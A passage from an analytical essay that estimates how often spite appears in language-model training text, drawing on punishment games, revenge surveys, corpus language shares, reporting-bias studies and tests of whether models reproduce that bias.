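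Andrews's results suggest smaller differences between the cities, but Riyadh and Muscat remain at the far end of the ranking. Differences may also be smaller when people do not play repeatedly in the same group. In a one-shot version of the game, students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey punished similarly, and their cooperation differed mainly because they had different expectations of each other. The sixteen-city ranking is therefore better evidence of how often people harm cooperators in repeated dealings than of how many people in each society are spiteful.

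### The languages of training text

Many language models are trained on text from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most of the Olmo 3 corpus. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages, reports that English accounts for 41.06% of the pages in a crawl from early 2026, German for 5.98%, Chinese for 4.99%, Korean for 0.84% and Arabic for 0.65%.

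English, German and Chinese are the languages of the seven cities with the least antisocial punishment, and together they make up 52% of the crawl. Arabic is the language of two of the three cities with the most. Russian is the main exception to this pattern, since it is common on the web but the Russian-speaking cities were in the upper half for antisocial punishment. Addresses ending in .ru alone supply 4.56% of the pages in Common Crawl's 2026 crawls.

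English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages but only 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Chinese has 5.6% of the pages and 14.3% of the speakers, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. Much of this mismatch may come from how the crawler selects pages. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that about 20% of all web pages are in English and about 19% in Chinese. If those estimates are right, the web as a whole matches the languages people speak much more closely than Common Crawl does.

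Developers then change the mix again by filtering pages by language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that the widely used FineWeb corpus keeps only pages that a classifier identifies as English, about 40% of the archive. *Olmo 3* applies an English filter with the same threshold to its web pages. The FineWeb2 corpus covers the pages that FineWeb left out, in more than 1,000 languages, but it is much smaller. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) calculates that English makes up 78% of the tokens in FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined, 55% in its own corpus, HPLT 3.0, and 38% in an older one, MADLAD-400.

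Some of the 78% is repeated text. FineWeb removes duplicate English pages only within each crawl, so a page can reappear in later crawls, whereas FineWeb2 removes duplicates across all crawls. A developer can also use only part of a corpus. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model, describes keeping a tenth to a third of the FineWeb2 documents in each of 20 large languages, including Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

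### What the mix does to an estimate

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of people in one society and 20% in another would harm a cooperator. The first society has 30% of the combined population but writes 90% of the text. Weighted by text, the average rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Weighted by population, it is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%. Using the population's rate for the text would overestimate the text's rate by a factor of about 2.4.

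The next table applies the same two invented rates, 5% for English and 20% for every other language, to real language shares. Using 20% for every other language exaggerates the contrast, because the German-speaking cities and Chengdu also had little antisocial punishment.

| Source of the weights | English share | Average with invented rates |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (English only) | about 100% | 5.0% |
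| FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined | 78% of tokens | 8.3% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 55% of tokens | 11.8% |
| Common Crawl, early 2026 | 41% of pages | 13.8% |
| MADLAD-400 | 38% of tokens | 14.3% |
| World's speakers | 18.5% of speakers | 17.2% |

The mix of societies is worth correcting for, but an error in the definition of spite can distort the estimate more. However the societies are weighted, the average must lie between the lowest rate and the highest. In this example the highest rate is four times the lowest, and the share of students who punished high contributors differed between Boston and Athens by a factor of less than six. Switching between a broad and a narrow definition changed the estimate from the money-burning games by a factor of about 17.

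### From a society to its text

The ranking gives some support for using language to stand for society. The three English-speaking cities had the three lowest levels of antisocial punishment, the German-speaking ones had the fourth, sixth and seventh lowest, and the two Arabic-speaking ones were among the three highest. But the sample included no city in South Asia, Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa, where many people write in English, Spanish or Portuguese. *M-GATE* reports that Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.01% of Common Crawl's pages, because the internet in the Philippines is largely in English. Most of what Filipinos write therefore counts as English text, and the example above would assign it a rate based on Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham.

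Web addresses do little to show which country a page comes from. In 2026, 44.95% of Common Crawl's pages were on .com or .net addresses, which could belong to anyone. The British and Australian country addresses, .uk and .au, together accounted for only 2.9%, so the country of origin of most English pages is unknown.

Text in a language may also have little to do with the people who speak it. Oepen and colleagues found that biblical websites supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 of the smaller language collections in HPLT 3.0, many of them for African languages. They are also machine-translating English documents to produce more training text for languages that have little. A spiteful act in such a translation reflects what English-language writers chose to describe.

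Students are also a poor proxy for writers. Herrmann and colleagues chose undergraduates of similar age and class to make the cities comparable, so they did not measure how other people in each society behave. In Bauer and colleagues' Slovak experiments, the rate for adults was about three times the rate for students. That difference within one country is nearly as large as the difference between the two invented societies.

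Societies also contribute different kinds of text. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a collection of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, about 37% of them in English, 6.5% in Russian, 6.2% in German and 1.1% in Chinese. Chinese has less than a quarter of the share here that it has of web pages in general. If news describes more spiteful acts than other writing does, Chinese-speaking societies supply fewer descriptions of spite than their share of all pages suggests. The weighted sum for a corpus would then need a separate weight and spite share for each type of text in each language.

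Norms about what people may print also matter, because a society where people often harm each other may still publish little about it. Censorship in state media could contribute to this gap. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state-media articles in FineWeb and separates editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. Controlled outlets supplied 34.9% of the state-media pages in a 2014 crawl and 93.1% in one from mid-2025. State media made up only about 0.2% of all pages in the later crawl, so this censorship can hardly change an estimate for English text. It could matter more in languages where state media publish much of the news.

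A direct check would measure spite in samples of text in each language and compare the results with the ranking of the cities. The manual inspection of HPLT 3.0 used a similar method, but fluent speakers of 23 languages marked random documents for pornography, garbled text and the wrong language, not for spite. The estimated range for pornography was 0–2% in English and 0–1% in Greek, Russian and German, so even that crude measure of offensive content did not follow the ranking. Readers also disagreed, with one Czech reader judging 34% of the texts unnatural and another only 1%. Judgments of spite would be at least as subjective, and a disagreement that large would hide a fourfold difference between societies.

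## Revenge people wish for and revenge they take

Money-burning and punishment games measure what people do to strangers during an hour in a laboratory. In surveys about revenge, people report what they have done to friends, colleagues and neighbors who wronged them, and what they wanted to do but never did. Both the acts and the wishes matter for estimating how much spite text contains, because people can write about either.

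### Counting wishers and avengers

Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, surveyed 1,767 members of a panel that represents the Dutch population. Of these, 597 said they had never felt vengeful. The other 1,170, about two-thirds of the sample, had felt vengeful, and 440 of them had taken revenge at least once in their lives (37.6% of those who had felt vengeful and 24.9% of everyone surveyed).

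The researchers asked about half of the avengers to describe what they did, and 139 gave a usable account. The most common act was to reject or ignore the offender (20% of acts). Reporting the offender to a boss, the police or a court made up 13%, and violence, verbal aggression and damage to reputation made up about 13% each. Theft and damage to property, the nearest equivalent to burning someone's money, made up 4%.

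Revenge was also usually slow. Only 14.4% of these avengers acted within a minute of the offense, while 64.7% waited at least a day and 48.2% at least a week. In most experiments, people can punish an offender only in the minutes after the offense.

*Situational Precursors of Revenge* (Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues), a second paper on the same survey, urges caution about the percentages. Anyone who denied ever feeling vengeful finished the questionnaire at once and still received full payment, so some people may have denied it to save time. The researchers had also announced the topic a month earlier and asked people to think of examples, which probably led more people to report vengeful feelings.

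### From people to occasions

For every person who had taken revenge, about 2.7 people had wanted it. This does not mean that there were 2.7 wishes for every act, because the survey counted people over their whole lives. Someone who wanted revenge once counts the same as someone who wants it every week. If those who had felt vengeful did so *w* times on average, and those who had taken revenge did so *a* times, then

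$$\frac{\text{wishes}}{\text{acts}} = \frac{1170}{440} \times \frac{w}{a} \approx 2.7 \times \frac{w}{a}$$

With an average of 20 wishes and two acts, for example, there would be about 27 wishes for every act.

A lifetime figure also rises with the number of occasions, even if people rarely act on any one of them. Suppose that everyone who feels vengeful acts on each wish with the same probability *q*. After *n* wishes, the chance of having acted at least once is $1-(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 37.6% gives very different values of *q*, depending on how many vengeful wishes people have in a lifetime:

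| Vengeful wishes in a lifetime | Chance of acting on each | Wishes per act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 9.0% | 11 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 210 |

If a few people act often and most never do, there are fewer wishes per act than the table shows. As an extreme example, if the 440 avengers each had ten wishes and acted on all of them, while the other 730 people had one wish each, there would be only 1.2 wishes per act.

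Elshout and colleagues' survey is better evidence that experiments inflate punishment than that they don't, although they concluded the opposite. They had suspected this inflation because a researcher who offers people the chance to punish seems to approve of it. They rejected the idea because their 37.6% lies between the 15% and 60% of people who punished unfair offers in a study of several societies. But that study measured responses within a single game, whereas the 37.6% covers every offense in a lifetime. If most vengeful people have never acted in decades of being wronged, their rate per occasion is probably far below the laboratory's.

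Crombag, Rassin and Horselenberg (2003), in *On vengeance*, came closer to measuring how often people act on a vengeful wish. They asked 513 young people to think of one recent incident that had made them feel vengeful. Fewer than half had acted on the feeling, so there were more than two wishes per act among the incidents they recalled. The ratio could be higher for vengeful wishes in general, because people may forget a passing wish sooner than one they acted on.

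The gap between wishing and acting is much larger for extreme harm. Manuel Eisner, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, led a study of 1,465 young people in Zurich. At 17, about 25% of the boys and 13% of the girls had imagined killing someone they knew within the past 30 days. At 20, the figures were 14% and 5.5%. Violent fantasies of all kinds were more common among those who had been mistreated. A 17-year-old girl who reported no mistreatment in the past year had a 23% chance of having had a violent fantasy in the past month, compared with 59% for a girl who reported five types of mistreatment.

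The study did not examine whether these thoughts led to violence, and people can have distressing thoughts of killing someone without wishing to do it. But imagining a killing can be far more common than committing one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one 20-year-old man in 100,000 kills someone he knows in a given year. For every such killer, at least 14,000 men of that age would have imagined doing it. If people write down what they imagine, the spite they voice will involve much more severe harm than they actually do.

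### When revenge is spite

*Desire for vengeance and revenge* (Seip, 2016) follows the social theorist Jon Elster in defining revenge as an attempt to impose suffering on those who made us suffer, at some cost or risk to ourselves. This definition doesn't specify the avenger's motive, so it covers both spiteful revenge and revenge meant to deter the offender or regain lost respect. Most of the avengers in Crombag and colleagues' survey said they had wanted to restore a balance of power, which could fit either kind of revenge.

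Some avengers mainly want the offender to understand. Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge sweet*, compared two possible sources of satisfaction: seeing the offender suffer, even by bad luck, and learning that the offender understands why the revenge happened. In a later experiment by Gollwitzer's team, described by the British Psychological Society, people who took revenge were more satisfied than those who didn't, but only if the offender sent a message showing that he or she understood the punishment. People who simply wanted to cause harm should have been satisfied without the message.

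Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, isolated the wish to harm by removing the message altogether. In their experiment, 111 young men in Zurich played the role of punisher in a series of games with three players:

1. The punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The researchers multiplied whatever they entrusted by a number between two and six.
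2. The trustee sent back none, a quarter or half of the money.
3. The punisher received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's earnings, by two francs for each franc spent.

In the open version, the trustee received a note about any punishment. In the hidden version, the trustee never learned of it and could not work it out from the final payment, because trustees did not know how much money they had started with. In a third version, a computer chose how much to send back.

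In the hidden version, people still punished trustees more for sending back nothing than for sending back half. They can't have been punishing only to teach a lesson, because a secret punishment doesn't teach one. They also punished a deliberate refusal more than the same result when the computer caused it. Dislike of inequality alone doesn't explain that difference, because the trustee was equally rich in both cases. They punished more in the open version, so many also wanted to send a message. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when the trustee had cheated the bystander.

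Crockett and colleagues reserve "spite" for harming people regardless of what they did, and call secret punishment of an offender retribution. Under the broader definition used here, secret punishment is also spite, because the punisher pays to cause the harm and gains nothing else. A few punishers also cut the earnings of trustees who had sent back half, and spent about as much doing so in secret as in the open. This antisocial punishment therefore looks more like a wish to hurt than an attempt to communicate.

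The experiment is better evidence that this motive exists than of how common it is, because all the punishers were men, with an average age of 23. The surveys cover more of the population but cannot separate the motives. "Feelings of revenge" could mean a wish for the offender to suffer, a wish for an apology or both, so the share of Dutch people who had felt vengeful, two-thirds, is an upper estimate of the share who had ever felt this kind of spite.

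### What people expect revenge to feel like

People seem to expect more satisfaction from revenge than they get. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert tested this in 2008 with an investment game, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In each group of four, one player was secretly working with the researchers and kept his dollar while sharing in what the others had invested. Some participants could pay a small fee to reduce this free rider's earnings, and others could not. A third set of participants, the forecasters, also could not punish him but predicted how they would feel if they did.

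The forecasters expected punishment to make them feel better. People who punished the free rider felt worse than those who could not, and kept thinking about the free rider longer. Yet they believed they would have felt even worse if they had been unable to punish. Those who could not punish thought it would have been satisfying.

Crombag and colleagues found a similar pattern in real life. Most people who had taken revenge said they felt good afterwards, but their vengeful feelings had faded no faster than those of people who had not acted. The Dish's *Revenge Isn’t Sweet* (2014) reports that 58% of the avengers in the study felt satisfaction and 16% triumph, but only 19% said their vengeful feelings had gone completely, compared with 40% of those who had done nothing. This does not show that revenge prolongs vengeful feelings, because the people with the strongest feelings may have been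 the most likely to act.

Later experiments by Andreas Eder and colleagues at the University of Würzburg suggest that revenge feels good at first and bad afterward, according to the British Psychological Society. The evidence on brooding is also mixed. In the Dutch survey, people who had not avenged an offense remembered dwelling on it slightly more than people who had (4.8 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). People who only imagine revenge never find out that it is disappointing, so text written before revenge, or instead of it, may make it look more rewarding than it is.

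### What it costs to act

People destroyed only slightly less when the money in a game was real than when it was imaginary, according to Jeon and Mago's summary of Masclet and Rebiere (2023), though the appeal of imagined revenge might suggest a much larger difference. Masclet and Rebiere compared real and hypothetical money in two games about giving and one about burning another player's money. The size of people's responses differed, but with both kinds of money people reacted in the same direction to the price of a decision and to who had started with more.

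That difference is small compared with the gap between wanting revenge and taking it. A likely reason is that a money-burning game leaves out most of the consequences of revenge, even when the money is real. The victim cannot find out who burned the money and retaliate, no friendship ends and nobody calls the police. A hypothetical choice in such a game is therefore a poor model of a vengeful wish in everyday life, where acting on the wish could have those consequences.

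The Dutch surveys support this explanation. Elshout and colleagues compared people describing an occasion when they took revenge with people describing one when they did not. The offenses against the avengers were no worse, and independent raters judged them, if anything, to be milder. But the avengers had been more able to react at the time (3.7 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), and the offender was less often a stranger (7.2% against 13.3%). The researchers conclude that opportunity may be a key factor in whether people take revenge, so some of those who had never taken it may not have had the chance.

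### Two weeks of ordinary offenses

Few people take revenge in any given week, but they respond to bad behavior all the time. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, sent 257 Dutch participants a short survey every evening for two weeks and collected reports of 1,507 norm violations, meaning behavior that the participants considered wrong. Participants reported at least one violation in 42.8% of the daily surveys. They responded as follows, sometimes in more than one way:

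| Response | On the day | When physically present | In the follow-up 7–14 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told someone else about it (gossip) | 44.1% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Confronted the offender | 35.4% | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| Avoided the offender | 34.8% | 37.4% | 27.9% |

None of these responses requires a wish to harm. Someone who tells a friend about a rude colleague may want sympathy, and someone who avoids the colleague may only want peace. Molho and colleagues acknowledge that their broad definition of punishment probably includes behavior that left the offender no worse off.

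Participants in the diary study felt similarly strong urges to punish whether they were the victim or had only seen or heard about the violation, but victims were much more likely to confront the offender. As in the surveys of revenge, the wish alone poorly predicts what people do.

Combining the diary with the survey of lifetimes gives a rough idea of how rarely people respond to a violation with what they would call revenge. Participants reported 901 violations against themselves in 2,888 daily surveys, which is about 114 per person a year, or 4,000 in 35 years. If each avenger in the Dutch survey had taken revenge five times over 35 years, the sample as a whole would have taken revenge about once for every 3,200 such violations. Even with 50 acts each, it would be once for every 320. The diary may exaggerate the number of violations, because a nightly question makes people notice more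 of them, but correcting for that would still leave revenge much rarer than confronting or avoiding the offender, which 35% do.

Much of the gap must come from differences in what people call revenge. Avoiding someone is one of the most common responses in the diary, and rejecting or ignoring someone is the most common form of revenge in the survey. These can be the same behavior, so a reader judging whether a passage describes revenge needs to know what the person wanted.

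People may also want punishment less when they can be well compensated instead. In *Why we don’t always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019), another player offered participants 10 cents of a dollar and kept 90. Participants could punish, which gave them 90 cents and left the other player with 10, or take some compensation and let the other player keep 90. When the compensation was small, most chose to punish, but that was also the more profitable choice. When both options paid them 90 cents, most let the other player keep the money.

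In a second experiment, participants could set both payments as they liked. On average they left the other player about 50 cents, so many still took some of the money away even though they could compensate themselves without doing so. The preference for compensation is therefore only partial, but it suggests that experiments offering punishment as the only remedy overstate how much people want to punish, much as Bauer and colleagues suspected that games offering only harm overstate nastiness.

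### Which of it reaches the page

Writing down a vengeful wish is easier than taking revenge, which requires an opportunity and carries risks. Wishes also last, and nearly half of the Dutch avengers waited at least a week, long enough to voice the wish to several people. *Revenge Fantasies After Experiencing Traumatic Events* (Goldner, Lev-Wiesel and Simon, 2019) suggests that imagining the offender's punishment can calm feelings of humiliation. If so, some people will write about revenge instead of taking it.

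Even if people wish for revenge more often than they take it, text may describe more acts than wishes, because the ratio in text also depends on how readily people write about each. Only the person who has a wish can report it at first hand, but the victim, witnesses, a court and a newspaper can all write about an act. If there are ten wishes per act and people describe each act five times as often as each wish, text contains two descriptions of wishes for every description of an act. If they describe each act 20 times as often, text contains two descriptions of acts for every description of a wish.

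The Dutch survey's results fit the idea that people write more readily about revenge they only wanted than about revenge they took, although the survey wasn't designed to test this. The researchers randomly assigned the 440 people who had taken revenge to describe either an occasion when they acted or one when they held back. About 62% of those asked about acting gave a usable description, compared with about 87% of those asked about holding back. Some of the first group said the act was too private to describe. The comparison is imperfect, because the first group had to describe both the offense and their revenge, while the second described only the offense.

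People also conceal their wishes for revenge, which complicates the surveys. Elshout and colleagues point out that the Dutch word for revenge, *wraak*, sounds bad enough to discourage people from admitting to it. In a pretest with 200 online workers, 76% could recall being the target of someone's revenge, about three times the share of the Dutch panel who admitted taking any. The two groups are not comparable, one avenger can have many targets, and people may see revenge where none was intended. Still, the gap is large enough that many people may have concealed their revenge or not thought of it as revenge.

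People may hide the motive even when they admit the act. Punishers in Crockett and colleagues' study rated retribution at only 1.75 out of 5 as a reason for their choices, against 3.06 for deterrence. Their retribution ratings were unrelated to how much they had spent punishing offenders in secret. Written accounts may therefore often present revenge as a lesson the offender needed, and a search for openly voiced spite would miss them.

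People who take revenge also play down the harm they do. On a seven-point scale of severity, those in the Dutch survey rated the original offense 5.9 and their own revenge 2.8, while independent raters gave both about 3.3. People who write about their revenge are therefore likely to present it as mild and deserved, and so to endorse spite as well as describe it.

Real acts of revenge are rarer than laboratory rates imply if experiments encourage punishment, and more common than surveys imply if people conceal revenge. These two objections to using behavioral evidence make the ratio of vengeful wishes to vengeful acts uncertain, but neither gives much reason to doubt that the wishes are more common in life.

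People sometimes take revenge by writing. Gossip, insults and humiliation made up about 31% of the acts described by Dutch people who had taken revenge, and all of these can be done in writing. Someone who posts a former partner's secrets is both expressing a wish for revenge and carrying it out, so anyone counting wishes and acts separately has to decide how to classify the post.

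## Verb counts: why murder is written about more than blinking

Games and surveys measure how often people harm one another or want to. Estimating how much of this appears in text also requires knowing which acts people write about, because writers strongly favor some acts over others. Gordon and Van Durme showed this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), mostly by counting words. They worked on programs that collect common-sense knowledge from text, and wanted to warn colleagues not to assume that whatever people often write about also happens often.

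### Counting verbs and crashes

Their main source was Google's counts of words and short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also used Knext, a program that reads sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and blogs and turns them into general claims, such as "a person may hug a person".

| Word or phrase | Occurrences in web text | Times Knext made the matching claim |
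|---|---|---|
| spoke | 11.6 million | 372,000 |
| laughed | 3.9 million | 179,000 |
| murdered | 2.84 million | 16,900 |
| breathed | 725,000 | 41,200 |
| hugged | 610,000 | 11,500 |
| blinked | 391,000 | 22,000 |
| was late | 369,000 | 31,200 |
| was on time | 24,000 | 14 |

"Murdered" is seven times as common as "blinked" in the web text, although a person blinks thousands of times a day. In the Knext column, murder is less common than blinking and breathing, partly because Knext discards a claim about murder if the sentence names no victim. The ranking depends on the counting method, but murder is far more prominent in both columns than in life.

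For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official figures. The last column below divides their count of mentions by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The separate figures for planes and cars mean little, because the text covers crashes from many years and countries, including fictional ones. The ratio is more reliable but still rough, because people write about famous air disasters for decades and may refer to a car crash only as "the accident". Even if such differences inflated the ratio a hundredfold, a plane crash would still get 180 times as many mentions.

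Good events also get extra attention. "Won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, even though races rarely have more winners than losers. Editors' and readers' preference for bad news is a separate influence, which headline experiments can measure.

### Why writers leave out the ordinary

Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two habits of communication. The first is to give listeners as much information as they need and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. People don't say "the man with two legs", because listeners already assume two legs. The second is to talk about what interests people, whether or not it is common.

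Whether people write about something depends on how important it is as well as how surprising. A scratch on the left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but people seldom mention it because it matters so little. Importance can be enough without surprise. A report on a forest fire will list the people killed and the homes destroyed, even if those losses were predictable, but not the chipmunks killed. The balance between surprise and importance also varies by genre, so a sports page and a business paper overreport different things.

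These habits suggest that people will write a lot about severe spite and little about petty spite. Someone who burns down a rival's shop has done something surprising and important, so the victim, the police, the local paper and perhaps a court will write about it. Someone who hides a colleague's favorite mug has done something unusual but trivial. The colleague may never learn that anyone hid it, and would have little to tell if they did.

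A single overrepresentation ratio for spite can mislead if writers mention severe acts much more readily than petty ones. In an invented example, a million acts include 1,000 petty spiteful ones and one severe one. Writers mention the petty acts twice as readily as ordinary acts, and the severe one 5,000 times as readily. For every million mentions of ordinary acts, the text would then contain about 2,000 mentions of petty spite and 5,000 of severe spite. The severe act would account for about 71% of the mentions of spite, even though it was only 0.1% of the spiteful acts.

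Laboratory money-burning games measure petty spite. Destroying €5 of a stranger's money is closer to hiding a mug than to arson, so their rates are for the kind of act whose frequency writers are least likely to exaggerate.

### A reporting weight for murder

Murder is a good act for measuring reporting bias because the authorities investigate most deaths that look violent and count the results. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared how often 20 acts and events happen with how often text mentions them. They took the murder figure, one in 229 American deaths, from Business Insider. To measure mentions, they searched Google's tally, mainly for phrases such as "person is murdered", and calculated each event's share of all the mentions they counted. Murder made up 2.99% of those mentions and dying 15.5%.

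Everybody dies once, so the number of mentions per murder, relative to mentions per death, is

$$\frac{0.0299 \div (1/229)}{0.155 \div 1} \approx 44$$

By this estimate, people write about a murder 44 times as readily as about an average death. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- *"Killed" means murdered.* Shwartz and Choi counted both words as mentions of murder, although by their own figures fatal accidents are about eight times as common. Subtracting their separate count for "killed" leaves 0.40% for "murdered" alone, which reduces the estimate from 44 to about 6.
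- *The American murder rate applies to everything in the text.* Web pages also describe wars, other countries and earlier centuries.
- *Each mention refers to a real death.* Novels contain invented murders, and a law that begins "if a person is killed" describes no death at all.
- *The phrase is equally typical of both events.* Most writers name the victim instead of writing "person", and they may do so more often for one kind of death than for the other.
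- *An average is good enough.* Some murders get far more attention than others.

Comparing murders with other deaths isolates what the violence adds, but the odds formula needs a comparison with all the other acts that people could describe. Gordon and Van Durme's raw count allows a cruder estimate of that:

1. A person who lives 78.5 years and performs 200 describable acts a day, the invented figure used earlier, performs about 5.7 million in a lifetime. With one murder per 229 lifetimes, there is one murder for every 1.3 billion acts.
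2. "Murdered" appears 2.84 million times in a trillion words. If one word in 20 reports an act, which is also an invented figure, one described act in about 17,600 is a murder.
3. Dividing 1.3 billion by 17,600 gives an overrepresentation ratio of about 75,000.

This version keeps the assumptions about real deaths and the American murder rate. It also counts every "murdered" as one report of a murder and leaves out reports that use only "killed" or "homicide". If one word in 100 reported an act, the ratio would be about 370,000.

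A ratio this large does not fit spite in general. If one act in 2,000 is spiteful, as in the earlier example, a ratio of 75,000 would make an implausible 97% of all described acts spiteful. Either spiteful acts are far rarer than the example assumed, or writers favor them far less than they favor murders. The second is very likely for the petty harm that experiments measure. The murder ratio is therefore more useful as a ceiling than as an estimate. Even with so high a ratio, murders remain a tiny share of described acts because they are so rare in life.

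### Why spite has no official count

Counting spiteful acts would require knowing why people acted, because the motive is what makes an act spiteful, whereas murders can be counted without knowing exactly why each killer acted. A slashed tire looks the same whether the slasher wanted to hurt the owner, impress friends or stop the car from leaving, and a police record of criminal damage can be complete even if the motive is unknown. Some countries count hate crimes, which are partly defined by motive, but those figures cover only malice that is directed at particular groups and leads to a crime.

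Most petty spite breaks no law, so crime statistics miss it. Nobody reports a colleague who withholds useful advice, and the colleague has every reason to claim a better motive. Murder statistics are no substitute, because someone who kills a witness to avoid prison may not care whether the victim suffers.

Researchers therefore have no real-world count of spiteful acts to compare with the number of written mentions. They could instead run a diary study in which a sample of people record their acts and motives, then count how many of those acts anyone later wrote about. This would directly measure how often ordinary spite gets written about, though participants would have to be honest about their motives, and the study would need to be very large to catch severe cases.

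### Whether models repeat the text's frequencies

A language model learns to predict text, so we might expect it to treat murder as more common than blinking. But text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day. Similarly, "What kind of person does that?" implies that an act is unusual. A model that combined many such clues could partly correct for reporting bias.

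Shwartz and Choi tested three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by having them complete phrases such as "The person is". The models gave more realistic weight than the text did to some everyday acts, such as eating, but exaggerated several rare events. Being murdered or killed made up 3.0% of the mentions in text, 5.2% of BERT's weight and 7.9% of RoBERTa's, but only 0.1% of GPT-2's. Overall, the raw text counts were closer to reality than any of the models. But thinking, breathing and blinking make up nearly 90% of the real total, so the overall comparison is weak evidence about violence.

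Colors allow a cleaner test because people can easily agree on what color something is. "Green banana" is much more common in books than "yellow banana", since a banana's color is worth mentioning mainly when it is unusual. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 objects come in each of 11 colors, and compared their answers with text counts and models' predictions. For objects with one typical color, such as carrots, the most frequent color in Google's book data was correct 43.9% of the time. The best models of each family they tested scored between 34% and 43%, and made errors similar to those in the text. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material and size. Models that had also learned from images did better but still showed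 the bias, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The models in both studies were small. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the color test on much larger ones. Given five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 named the typical color of single-color objects 82.3% of the time, and Google's PaLM reached 80.8%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), its answers moved closer to human judgments and slightly further from the text counts.

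Scale therefore overcame at least this form of reporting bias, though the wording of the test may have helped. The prompt was about the color of "most" bananas, and writers usually use "most" to describe what is normal. A model could answer correctly by learning how people write such sentences, without correcting its predictions anywhere else.

Language models are worse at telling plausible events from unlikely ones, such as acts of spite, than from impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models give a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. When the other sentence was usually impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), five models chose correctly 93% to 98% of the time. When it was merely unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), they chose correctly 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people.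 Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may be one reason, because text contains many unlikely events but almost no impossible ones. Confusion about who did what to whom could also explain some of the errors, because most of the unlikely sentences were made by swapping two people.

More recent work suggests that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to what a model has learned about events. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models that had not been further trained as assistants. In the hardest comparison, no model did better than chance. Models tended to assign a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer giving it one, because brakes and cars occur together in text.

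A model may still represent internally how unusual an event is. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity on matched sentences, such as ones about cooling a drink with ice, snow or fire. They averaged the differences to find a direction that separated probable events from improbable or impossible ones. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this direction sorted new sentences at least as well as the probabilities the models assigned to them, and sometimes much better. So a model can assign a high probability to a sentence about a rare act and still represent the act as unusual.

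Scale has not removed reporting bias from models that combine text with images. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied what people leave out of image captions. Caption writers rarely mention how many people are in a picture or what is absent from it, and only about 0.1% of captions in one large collection describe where objects are relative to each other. More data and more parameters did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning in models trained on such captions, and barely helped with negation. People did include the missing information when asked for it. Further training on data with many counting examples raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary data.

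Some commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial questions, but only 64.7% on negation, where guessing would give 25%. These models' developers may have deliberately collected the missing information, so scale may not explain their scores. The newest models in the study, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also far behind those of late 2026.

Together, these tests make it likely that a large current model can answer a direct question about how common something is, even where text misrepresents its frequency. They don't show how well it would do on spite. A model can learn the murder rate from a page that states it, but no page gives the rate of petty spite, and people's impressions of it come partly from the same distorted stories.

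### Knowing that an act is rare and writing it often

Crime novelists know that murder is rare, but they put one in every book. If a novel describes 10,000 acts and murders occurred in fiction at the real-life rate estimated above, there would be one murder in about 130,000 novels. A model that continues crime stories well must therefore produce murders far more often than they happen in real life. It should reproduce the text's frequencies when predicting what a writer will write next, but not when someone asks how people behave.

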